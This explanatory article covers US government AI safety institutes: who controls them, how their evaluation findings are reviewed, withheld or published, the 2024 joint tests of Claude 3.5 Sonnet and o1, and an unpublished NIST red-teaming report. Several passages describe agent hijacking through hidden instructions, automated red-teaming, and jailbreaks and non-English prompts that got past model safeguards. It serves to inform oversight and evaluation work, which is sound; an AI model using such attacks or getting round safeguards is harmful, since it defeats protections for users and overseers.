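# Government AI safety institutes and what happens to their findings when administrations change

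## What government AI safety institutes are and who controls them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for measuring their risks. It usually has no power to regulate the companies that build the models. Britain and the United States each announced an institute in November 2023, and several other governments followed. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. It was first called the AI Safety Institute (AISI), then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

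The staff of a government AI safety institute produce findings, meaning technical results or conclusions, whether published or unpublished. Their superiors answer to elected politicians. When the government changes, the new one takes over the institute's unfinished tests and unpublished reports and can decide what happens to them.

### What an institute does

Most of the work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Staff give the model a set of tasks, score its answers and compare the scores with those of other models or of people. In a March briefing for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) described four kinds of evaluation that the US institute runs. Automated tests cover general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. National security evaluations test for skills in hacking, chemistry and biology that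 could help an attacker as well as a researcher. The third kind is quick assessments of new Chinese models, and the fourth tests the security of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves.

The agent work gives an idea of the labour behind a single finding. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an email. To study this, staff built an imitation of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, so they could test these attacks without touching anyone's real data. They also automated red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. Their program generates attacks, keeps and varies the ones that work best, and records how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST says it does this extra work because standard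 security tests often make models look more secure than they are against an attacker who adapts.

The institute also produces methods for evaluating models. In November, it asked for public comment on a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in an announcement titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). Uplift is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it.

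Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model before its public release, using access granted by the developer, who can still fix any weakness that testers find. The US institute arranges it through memoranda of understanding. According to the March briefing, these provide for privileged access before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service so that staff may try to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first such agreements in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so an institute can test one without the developer's consent.

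The US institute depends on voluntary agreements, which developers may decline to sign. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, can demand trial data from a drug company and keep the drug off the market. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it," as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

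The line between an institute and a standards body is less clear, since the US institute sits inside one, NIST. Standards bodies write specifications and guidance for whole classes of products and seldom judge individual products. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory does this kind of work on AI, and the institute writes guidance too. But the institute also tests specific companies' models, including some from foreign companies, and its results can help or hurt those companies. This gives politicians a reason to care about its work that they rarely have with a guideline on statistical methods.

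Private evaluators, such as the non-profits METR and SecureBio, do much of the same testing, and the US institute has research agreements with both. The institute also has access to other parts of the government. It chairs a task force on AI and national security whose members include the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and it can draw on their specialists and pass findings to them. A private evaluator has to maintain good relations with the companies that give it access, and perhaps with its donors, but no cabinet secretary can replace its director, as one can at the US institute.

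### Who appoints whom

The US chain of command has four offices, starting with the president, who appoints the Commerce Secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the Secretary at will. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the president also appoints the director of NIST with the Senate's consent, and the director, whose legal title is Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, reports directly to the Secretary. Those provisions set no fixed term or conditions for removal, so the president can dismiss the director too.

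By law, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the head of the institute, along with all of NIST's other officers and employees except NIST's own director. The Senate doesn't vote on the post, so a Secretary can replace the head quickly, and a president can do the same by pressuring the Secretary.

*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned as head in July 2026 after three months, and that Arvind Raman, whom the Senate had just confirmed as NIST director, took over as acting head. This shortened the chain, since Raman then held two of its four offices. Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted four days before the White House forced him out, according to The Hill, as cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In October, the administration was planning to have three of the institute's senior officials report to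 two White House officials outside the statutory chain, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information.

### Three names in three years

The date of the first renaming comes from *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from the advocacy group ARI.

| Date | Event | Name of the institute |
|---|---|---|
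| January 1, 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 becomes law and gives NIST duties on AI | None yet |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI | None yet |
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces an institute within NIST | AISI |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give the institute access to models | AISI |
| January 2025 | President Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110 | AISI |
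| June 3, 2025 | Secretary Lutnick announces the first renaming | CAISI |
| June 2, 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | CAISI |
| September 29, 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14434, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language | CAISSI, in use by mid-October |

### What the work rests on

Some of the entries in that table are much harder to reverse than others. The legal basis for the institute's work comes from statutes, executive orders and directives from the Commerce Secretary.

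A statute is the most durable legal basis. To repeal one, a new president needs majorities in both houses of Congress, and in practice usually sixty votes in the Senate. The National AI Initiative Act became law as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto, which was unrelated to AI. Its provisions for NIST, now in the U.S. Code, list what the agency "shall" do and what its director "may" do. NIST must advance standards and guidelines for AI, support technical standards for trustworthy systems, and support guidelines for testing whether training data are biased. It must also work on a risk management framework, which Congress made voluntary for industry. The director may support research on measuring safety and robustness, or set up testbeds to study how systems fail.

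These duties are less binding than they appear. An agency can "support the development" of a guideline with a large team or with one part-time scientist. The Act authorised between $64 million in 2021 and $93.7 million in 2025 for the work, with the amount rising each year, and gave no figure for later years. Its provisions for NIST do not mention an AI safety institute, which did not exist when Congress wrote them. A government could therefore close the institute and still claim to be carrying out the Act, as long as someone at NIST kept working on AI standards.

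An executive order is a presidential instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Biden, for example, used Executive Order 14110 to have NIST write guidance on red-teaming and the Commerce Department collect safety test results from developers of the largest models. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, within days of returning to office. Congress did not vote on the order or its revocation. A later Trump order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described Biden's order as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The institute survived the revocation because NIST still had its statutory duties and the new Commerce Secretary chose to keep the institute running.

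A president can rename the institute by executive order but cannot amend the law it operates under. In the order that led to the institute's third name, Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until Congress or the agencies amend them, so NIST runs the renamed centre under a law that still refers to artificial intelligence. Trump also asked his science adviser to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

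The institute's mandate is a Secretary's directive, the easiest of the three to undo. In June 2025 Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI with a press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It keeps the body within NIST and lists six tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few smaller edits. The next Secretary could quickly rewrite or drop the list, within whatever conditions Congress has attached to the money.

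### Four points where politics can enter

Political leaders can intervene in technical work at four points: the agenda (what staff study), the wording (what they call it), the result (what they conclude) and the release (whether anyone outside can read it). Suppose, for example, that an institute tests whether a new model helps untrained people grow a dangerous virus. Volunteers who use the model complete 40% of the laboratory steps correctly, while volunteers with only a search engine complete 25%.

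- Agenda: before the study starts, a Secretary moves the biology team to hacking tests, and nobody ever measures the 40% and the 25%.
- Wording: the study goes ahead, but an official has the authors replace "safety" with "security" throughout and give the report a new title. The numbers stay as they were.
- Result: an official has the authors drop the most successful volunteers from the count, and the 40% becomes 28%.
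- Release: the report is accurate and complete, and an official leaves it in a drawer because the developer is about to open a large factory.

Choosing what an institute studies is an ordinary part of government. Voters elect people partly to decide what public laboratories should spend money on, and a new administration that cares more about hacking than about biological viruses may say so and move staff accordingly. Congress can restrict the choice, as it did when it required NIST to work on bias in training data. Leaders can also abuse this power by steering staff away from questions whose answers they fear. Even then, the findings staff do produce remain true, and outsiders can see which topics are missing from the published list.

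A test result is evidence about a model because a different model could have produced a different result. If an official alters the result, it reflects what the official wanted. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest test gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. A reassuring report then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4.5. If readers think there is an even chance that officials would change any alarming result to a reassuring one, they would expect reassuring reports for 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones, and the same report would multiply the odds by only about 1.6. The report loses this value even if officials never changed it, as long as readers think they might have. One known case of tampering therefore makes the same institute's honest work less useful as evidence.

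Wording falls somewhere between the two. Replacing one label with another may cause only some confusion. But the words describing a number often express the conclusion, so an official who changes "substantial uplift" to "modest uplift" has altered the result even if the data stay the same.

Decisions about release are harder to judge, because there can be good reasons to withhold a report. A report on viruses may contain instructions that no one should publish, and a developer that shares an unreleased model expects the institute to protect its trade secrets. The law leaves the decision open, since the NIST director "may" issue bulletins for the public "when necessary". Withholding reports also does a different kind of harm than altering them. If officials withhold every alarming report and publish every reassuring one unaltered, each published report in the invented example keeps its full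 weight of 4.5, provided that nobody picked the most favorable of several test runs. But readers don't see the alarming results, and those who never learned that a test took place have no reason to ask for them.

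## How a test result becomes a public document

A finding reaches the NIST website in seven steps: the choice of a model, an access agreement, testing, technical review, review by the developer, review by other agencies and political officials, and publication. The US institute has described its testing in great detail but has said very little about the later reviews.

### Choosing a model and getting access

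The institute's managers can download an open-weight model at any time, but they need the developer to provide an unreleased one. Either side can therefore stop a test of an unreleased model before it starts, and an outsider would rarely know. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, but it names none of those models. NIST's online list of the institute's releases includes only a handful of reports on particular models, so the government has published no account of most of these tests.

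The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda of understanding, which record what both sides intend to do and which a court would not normally enforce. The August 2024 versions set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement doesn't define a major model or set a deadline for providing one.

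The institute later renegotiated both memoranda. In a May 2026 announcement, NIST said this brought them into line with the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, a Trump administration policy document. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the two partnerships "ongoing" under "updated MOUs". NIST's announcement also included new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, without stating their legal form. These agreements cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. NIST adds that developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, which lets staff measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

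The institute's arrangement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations, is more formal than a memorandum, whose rules are whatever the two sides write down. NIST's *Announcement* calls the arrangement a CRADA, or cooperative research and development agreement. Federal law defines this type of contract and sets confidentiality rules that an outsider can look up. The agency may not disclose trade secrets it gets from its partner, and may keep comparable results of the joint work confidential for up to five years.

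Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement includes the text of an agreement or says who may publish results, whether a developer can object, or how long a developer has to review a draft. On the handling of results, NIST says in the 2026 announcement only that the agreements "support information-sharing". In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft promises to "share what we learn" as the work goes on, but it gives no date and doesn't say whether this includes the government's findings. So when the institute publishes nothing about a model, an outsider can't tell whether the agreement forbade publication, the company objected, or an official decided against it.

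### Testing and the reviews that follow

The US institute and its British counterpart (UK AISI) described how they tested models in two long reports in late 2024. According to the report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran the model on a practice set of tasks and read the output by hand, looking for problems in the prompts or the test environment that might have hurt its performance. They fixed those problems, ran the full set of tasks, checked the results and wrote them up.

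Testing OpenAI's o1 took longer because the version the company supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Institute staff adapted their own software and ran all the tests, then found that some faults remained and ran everything again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A developer can therefore delay a test without refusing it, by sending a model late or in poor working order. Delays matter because the testers have only a limited period before release. Readers know about the trouble with o1 only because the testers reported it.

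Technical review comes next. Colleagues ordinarily check a NIST scientist's manuscript before it goes to an internal editorial board, which can return it for more work. Outsiders can't tell whether a paper is delayed because a reviewer raised hard questions or because a manager suppressed it. The title pages of the two 2024 reports list only the institutes, so a journalist who wondered whether the text had changed would have no listed author to ask.

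Other agencies take part well before there is a final draft. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and assessed how hard and realistic the tasks were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Any of these agencies could ask for cuts on security grounds. The technical report credits the cyber specialists but has no section on what they concluded, and a reader can't tell whether anyone asked for one to be removed.

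The institutes also gave their findings to each company before it released the model. This lets a company fix weaknesses, correct mistakes and point out trade secrets. NIST doesn't say whether Anthropic or OpenAI also read the draft reports or could ask for changes. Even without that right, a company has some leverage, because access is voluntary and a company that dislikes one report can withhold its next model. Institute staff might consider that risk even if the company never mentioned it.

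Political officials can intervene at any point, and they have the final say on release. The NIST director and the Commerce Secretary can hold back a report without giving a public reason. As of November 2026, officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Informal reporting is harder to trace than formal approval because an official can object by phone and leave no document.

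Some of what the public knows about this stage comes from leaks. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) describes a reported order to stop public reports on the abilities of leading models. On November 8, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) made the broader claim that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". Sixteen days later, NIST released its draft on measuring uplift, so any halt doesn't seem to cover documents about methods.

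The government's rules for testing are also largely hidden. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable of their time, in August 2026 but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal documents. It received 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

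Officials can still change a document after it is public. The o1 page lists a NIST update on February 4, 2025, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists one on March 20, 2025. Both dates are after Trump took office. Neither page lists what changed, and the edits may have been trivial. Readers can check by comparing each page with a copy saved before the update. UK AISI also posted both summaries on a site that American officials don't control.

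### Numbered documents, web posts and company reports

The institute's work reaches the public through numbered NIST documents, posts on the NIST website, and reports that developers write about their own models. Some of these are much easier than others to block without anyone noticing.

Numbered documents are slow to produce but easy to track. NIST publishes a draft, invites comments, revises the text and may publish another draft. For a guide to measuring information security, NIST (2022) posted an annotated outline, took comments for fifteen weeks, warning that all of them would become part of the public record, and promised a complete draft for a second round. Each draft has a permanent identifier with a suffix, such as "ipd" for an initial public draft or "2pd" for a second one, and NIST keeps a public list of current drafts. If officials drop a document halfway, anyone can see that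 no new version has followed the last draft.

Five numbered documents cover testing AI models or managing their risks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives the status of AI 800-2, and NIST's list of the institute's releases includes no final version of either AI 800-1 or AI 800-2.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse powerful models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
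| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Initial public draft; comments closed March 31, 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Published |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Initial public draft, November 24, 2026; comments open until February 22, 2027 |

NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1 in the last days of the Biden administration. Outsiders can see that NIST still has not published a final version almost two years later, but they cannot see why.

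AI 800-3 deals with a problem that affects nearly every evaluation. A model's score on a fixed set of questions can differ from its expected score on all questions of that kind, and the two need separate calculations, as ExecutiveGov notes in its summary. The document recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can separate an AI model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. If specified correctly, these can quantify the uncertainty more precisely than simple averages. AI 800-4 draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review to describe current practices and unsolved problems in monitoring.

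The uplift draft belongs to a new series, SP 2400, which NIST uses for "super intelligence". A draft on attacks against machine learning systems, which NIST (2026) released two weeks earlier with comments due by December 18, is in the same series. Anyone watching only the AI 800 series would have missed both.

All of these documents give guidance or discuss methods. Results for a particular company's model have come out as web posts, sometimes with a technical report attached. These posts don't need a comment round, so they can appear within weeks. But this also means that if an official decides not to publish a post, there is no earlier public draft to show that it was planned.

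The institute has also published posts summarising research with outside partners. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model, and much more often against some than others. Several AI companies were partners in the research paper behind the post. The post doesn't name the models, whereas the institute's short assessments of Chinese models name both the model and the developer.

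Developers usually publish their own report, often called a system card, with a major new model. In the one for o1, OpenAI mentions the tests by the American and British institutes and adds that they are "not included in this report". Even this mention is useful, because readers learn from it that a government result exists. Developers sometimes disclose more. In September 2025, NIST referred readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements that followed from the institute's tests (NIST, 2025). The companies decided what those posts would cover, and a company has little reason to publicize a weakness it hasn't fixed.

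### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the two institutes published their results four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the institutes published those results thirteen days later. The first users of each model therefore didn't have the findings that the company already had at release.

The institutes ran separate tests and consulted each other on methods. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. In many tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a record of the steps so far, the model proposed an action, and the software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This repeated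 until the model finished or reached the step limit.

To test hacking, the US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges that Stanford researchers had collected from competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. In the o1 tests, each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score, Pass@10, is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once. UK AISI used 47 challenges, including 32 private ones whose answers a model was less likely to have seen in its training data.

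NIST's two summaries give these main figures, each next to the best score among the models that the testers used for comparison:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level hacking tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
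| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The largest lead for o1 is on the American hacking challenges, where it solved 18 of 40 (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The report gives a standard error for each score, a measure of how much it might have moved with a different sample of challenges. For o1 this is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points, so the two scores could easily be closer than they look. But the models attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any other model solved, including four that the best comparison model did not. If the two were equally good and each of those four could have gone either way, one or the other would win all four about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a real lead. Three of o1's successes, all in cryptography,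 were on challenges that no other model solved, and NIST singled out cryptography as the exception to a performance otherwise largely on par with the comparison models.

Comparing the two reports is harder. The December comparison models were the three from November plus the upgraded Sonnet. If nothing else had changed, the best comparison score in December should match the higher of the two November figures, Sonnet's and the best comparison model's. It nearly does for software engineering, at 67% in December against 66% in November, but the figures are 58% against 47% for general reasoning and 49% against 57% for machine learning. Sonnet's own score on the apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 36% to 46%. NIST's summaries don't explain these shifts. New tasks, different agent software or a different choice of comparison models for a given test could be the reason. Some of the shifts are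 as large as the gaps between models in the table, and the December report warns that its error bars don't cover changes in agent design.

The o1 report also contradicts itself on one score. The introduction to its hacking chapter gives o1 46% on apprentice-level tasks, while the results section gives 36% on 13 tasks, which NIST's summary also uses. Neither figure is easy to confirm, since solving five of 13 tasks would be 38% and solving four would be 31%. The report gives the same 36% for apprentice-level tasks in finding software vulnerabilities, so someone may have copied the number from there. Outsiders can catch such a mistake only if the report is published.

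In biology, the US institute used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The benchmark's creators had already measured how PhD-level experts scored on them. Without extra tools, Sonnet scored well below the experts in every category tested except reading data tables. When staff gave it bioinformatics software, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The o1 model also scored below the experts on everything but tables, and it too improved with tools.

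The least flattering result concerned Sonnet's safeguards. US staff tried publicly known jailbreaks, inputs designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and in most cases they worked. UK AISI used public and private jailbreaks and could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST published both results and added that other companies' systems had similar weaknesses. In November 2024, then, an unwelcome finding could get through all the reviews, even though the institute depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access.

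Both reports state that the results should not be used to judge whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The testers had little time and spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so the scores may understate what the models could do. They expected users to find techniques they had missed. In the Sonnet tests, they had tuned their agent software to Sonnet, which could have put the other models at a disadvantage.

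The reports leave some things out for reasons a reader can guess. The Sonnet report calls one jailbreak only "Known Attack #1", presumably to avoid advertising it. The o1 report has no chapter on safeguards, perhaps because the version OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for release. UK AISI had only two hacking tasks at expert level and none at the level of state-backed hackers, where tasks are hard to automate. It also did not test how well the model could trick people into giving up access.

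Staff did obtain the British biology results, but both reports state that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". Neither summary gives a reason, though caution about dangerous information would be a natural one. Readers can still learn from the statement that the findings exist, and can ask about them.

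## The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

In October 2024, the same autumn as the tests of Sonnet and o1, another part of NIST helped run a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The participants wrote a report on what they found. NIST has not published it, and people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back because a new president was about to take office.

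### The exercise in Arlington

The exercise was part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which NIST (2024) described as an internal effort to develop a testing environment. Staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory designed ARIA, so it was separate from the AI safety institute but answered to the same NIST director and Commerce Secretary. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) sets out three levels of testing. Testers use scripted prompts to check whether a system does what its developer claims, red-teamers try to break it, and ordinary users try it on everyday tasks.

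Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, recruited the red-teamers. Anyone in the United States could join an online round, and companies could volunteer their AI office tools for testing in a second round in Arlington (Axios, *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI*, 2024). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers enrolled 457 people. The online participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel assistant to make factual errors, and a television guide to reveal spoilers.

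NIST chose these trivial-sounding tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. A system that reveals a plot twist to a user who asked not to hear it may also fail to protect personal data. Schwartz and colleagues treated the quality of the stand-ins as an open question to be checked in each round of testing.

The 30 highest scorers received invitations to Arlington. One of them, a humanities PhD, describes the event in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* and mentions talking there with people from NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House science office. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises WIRED's story, reports about 40 participants. It names four targets: Llama, which is Meta's open-weight model; Anote, a platform for building AI models; a tool from Synthesia that makes video avatars;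 and a security product made by Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns. The companies sent representatives too.

The outside participants worked in two teams. They first tried to make each of the companies' systems misbehave in six categories of risk taken from AI 600-1, a companion to NIST's voluntary risk management framework. AI 600-1 lists risks of generative AI and actions that companies can take against them. The participants then had to judge whether the document was useful for this kind of testing.

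The participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Some safeguards failed when testers wrote in a language other than English. Other systems disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. The participants also concluded that some of the categories in AI 600-1 were too loosely defined to be useful.

The figure of 139 counts successes and is hard to interpret without the report. Neither The Decoder nor the organisers give the number of attempts, how the successes were divided among the four systems, or who decided that a method was new. The same trick worded differently by two testers might count as one method or two. The verdict on AI 600-1 depends less on counting, but it also needs supporting evidence. Kennedy and colleagues write that the exercise was partly a response to critics who considered popular lists of AI risks too general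 to apply. If the organisers already held that view, readers would want to see which categories failed and on what examples.

### What WIRED reported

WIRED published its story in August 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, several people familiar with the matter said the report was complete and officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of climate change and tobacco research. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

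The participant confirms part of this. In a later blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), they write that "the report we wrote" never appeared, date this to January 2025 and invite readers to "draw your own conclusions". The post is first-hand evidence that a report existed, but much weaker evidence about the motive, since the participant did not work at NIST and wrote the post after reading WIRED's story.

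Nobody in these accounts describes an order, a request or a phone call from Trump's team. If WIRED's sources are right, officials who still worked for Biden made the decision by guessing what their successors would dislike. They had reason to be cautious, because the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. A report on disinformation and other failings of American companies' products could also have drawn attention to ARIA just as new leaders were deciding which programmes to keep.

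This kind of withholding is unusually hard to prove because a journalist or a court would look for an order to suppress the report, and there may never have been one.

### Other explanations

NIST may have run out of time. The conference ended on October 26, 86 days before the inauguration, and NIST often takes longer than that to publish. But WIRED's sources described a finished report, and NIST released other documents during the transition. Fenwick's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2024) noted the release of the ARIA design document by December 20, and the second draft of NIST's guidance on misuse followed in January. The design document took its list of risks from AI 600-1 and included harmful bias as something ARIA would measure, so officials were not holding back everything that a Republican administration might dislike. However, the document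 described methods and contained no unflattering results about named companies.

Ordinary review could also have caused a delay. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Counted from the end of the conference, that period ran out on January 24, four days after Trump took office. A careful reviewer might therefore have had good reason to hold the report until after the inauguration, when publishing it had become politically difficult. This would explain withholding the attacks better than withholding the assessment of AI 600-1, which NIST could have published separately without helping any attacker. Neither review nor a shortage of time before the inauguration explains why the report has stayed unpublished for almost two years since.

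Reviewers may have had doubts about the quality of the work. Public red-teaming is a young method. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 26 people and observation of three such events, found basic questions still open, including who should take part, what counts as bad behaviour by a model and how to use the results. The Arlington exercise was short and small, and its participants had qualified by doing well on stand-in tasks. The organiser was also close to the programme. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) lists Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence among its contributors as a NIST associate.

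NIST has published uncertain data from the same programme, though, in its later report on the ARIA pilot (NIST, 2025). Annotators judging whether a system had broken its rules answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide in another 111 cases, about 15% of the total. The report also described plans to improve the method. NIST could have published the Arlington report in the same way, with a plain statement of its limits. None of the people in The Decoder's summary mentions doubts about quality as a reason for withholding it.

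Anticipation of political trouble is therefore the best-supported explanation for what happened in January 2025, although all the direct evidence for it comes from unnamed people who spoke to one magazine. The former employee's remark suggests that similar studies were already hard to release under Biden, so the report might have stalled even if the Democrats had won the election. The change of president may have turned a slow and reluctant review into a decision not to publish.

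### After the inauguration

Trump's appointees could have released the report at any time from January 20, 2025. According to The Decoder, an anonymous participant suspected that resistance to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) kept it unpublished. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction made with AI's help.

The record gives the first theory only limited support. NIST's pilot report, published under Trump, still described the meal-planning task as a stand-in for risks "such as harmful bias". In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division that works on ARIA, named misinformation among the harms that the pilot covered. But Schwartz and colleagues had planned to score the pilot's systems on four kinds of risk, including safety and bias, and the published scores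 cover only validity, meaning whether a system's output met the requirements of its intended use. NIST may have dropped the others for political reasons or because they were harder to measure.

The programme survived, and NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. It also published results from the much larger contest in hijacking AI agents, for which the institute helped to design the analysis. The new leadership evidently accepted red-teaming by volunteers, at least when it concerned security and the public results did not name the models.

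Staff turnover may also have mattered. Reva Schwartz, first author on both ARIA planning documents, had moved to a private firm by October 2025 and is not among the pilot report's authors. If a report loses its main supporter inside an agency, it can stay unpublished without anyone deciding again to withhold it.

In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of red-teaming that the participants had done in Arlington, as The Decoder points out. The officials who held the report back may therefore have misjudged their successors, at least in part. They had some grounds for caution, because the plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework. But someone who has to guess at a new leader's objections has reason to withhold too much, which can include work that the leader would have accepted or even wanted.

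### What has become public since

NIST's report on the ARIA pilot, published on November 13, 2025, is not the unpublished red-teaming report, though the two are easy to confuse because both came out of ARIA's work in the autumn of 2024 and involved red-teaming. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of seven applications from five organisations on the three stand-in tasks. The online round was part of that pilot, but the Arlington exercise had different targets and a different purpose.

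| | ARIA pilot | Arlington exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Seven applications from five organisations | Four systems from four owners |
| Tasks | Television spoilers, meal planning, travel | Six categories of risk from AI 600-1, in office software |
| Main question | Can NIST measure how well an application holds up in use? | How do the systems fail, and does AI 600-1 help testers to find out? |
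| Main results | 508 annotated conversations and example scores for validity | 139 ways round safeguards; some risk categories too vague to use |
| How they became public | NIST report, November 2025 | WIRED's story, August 2025 |

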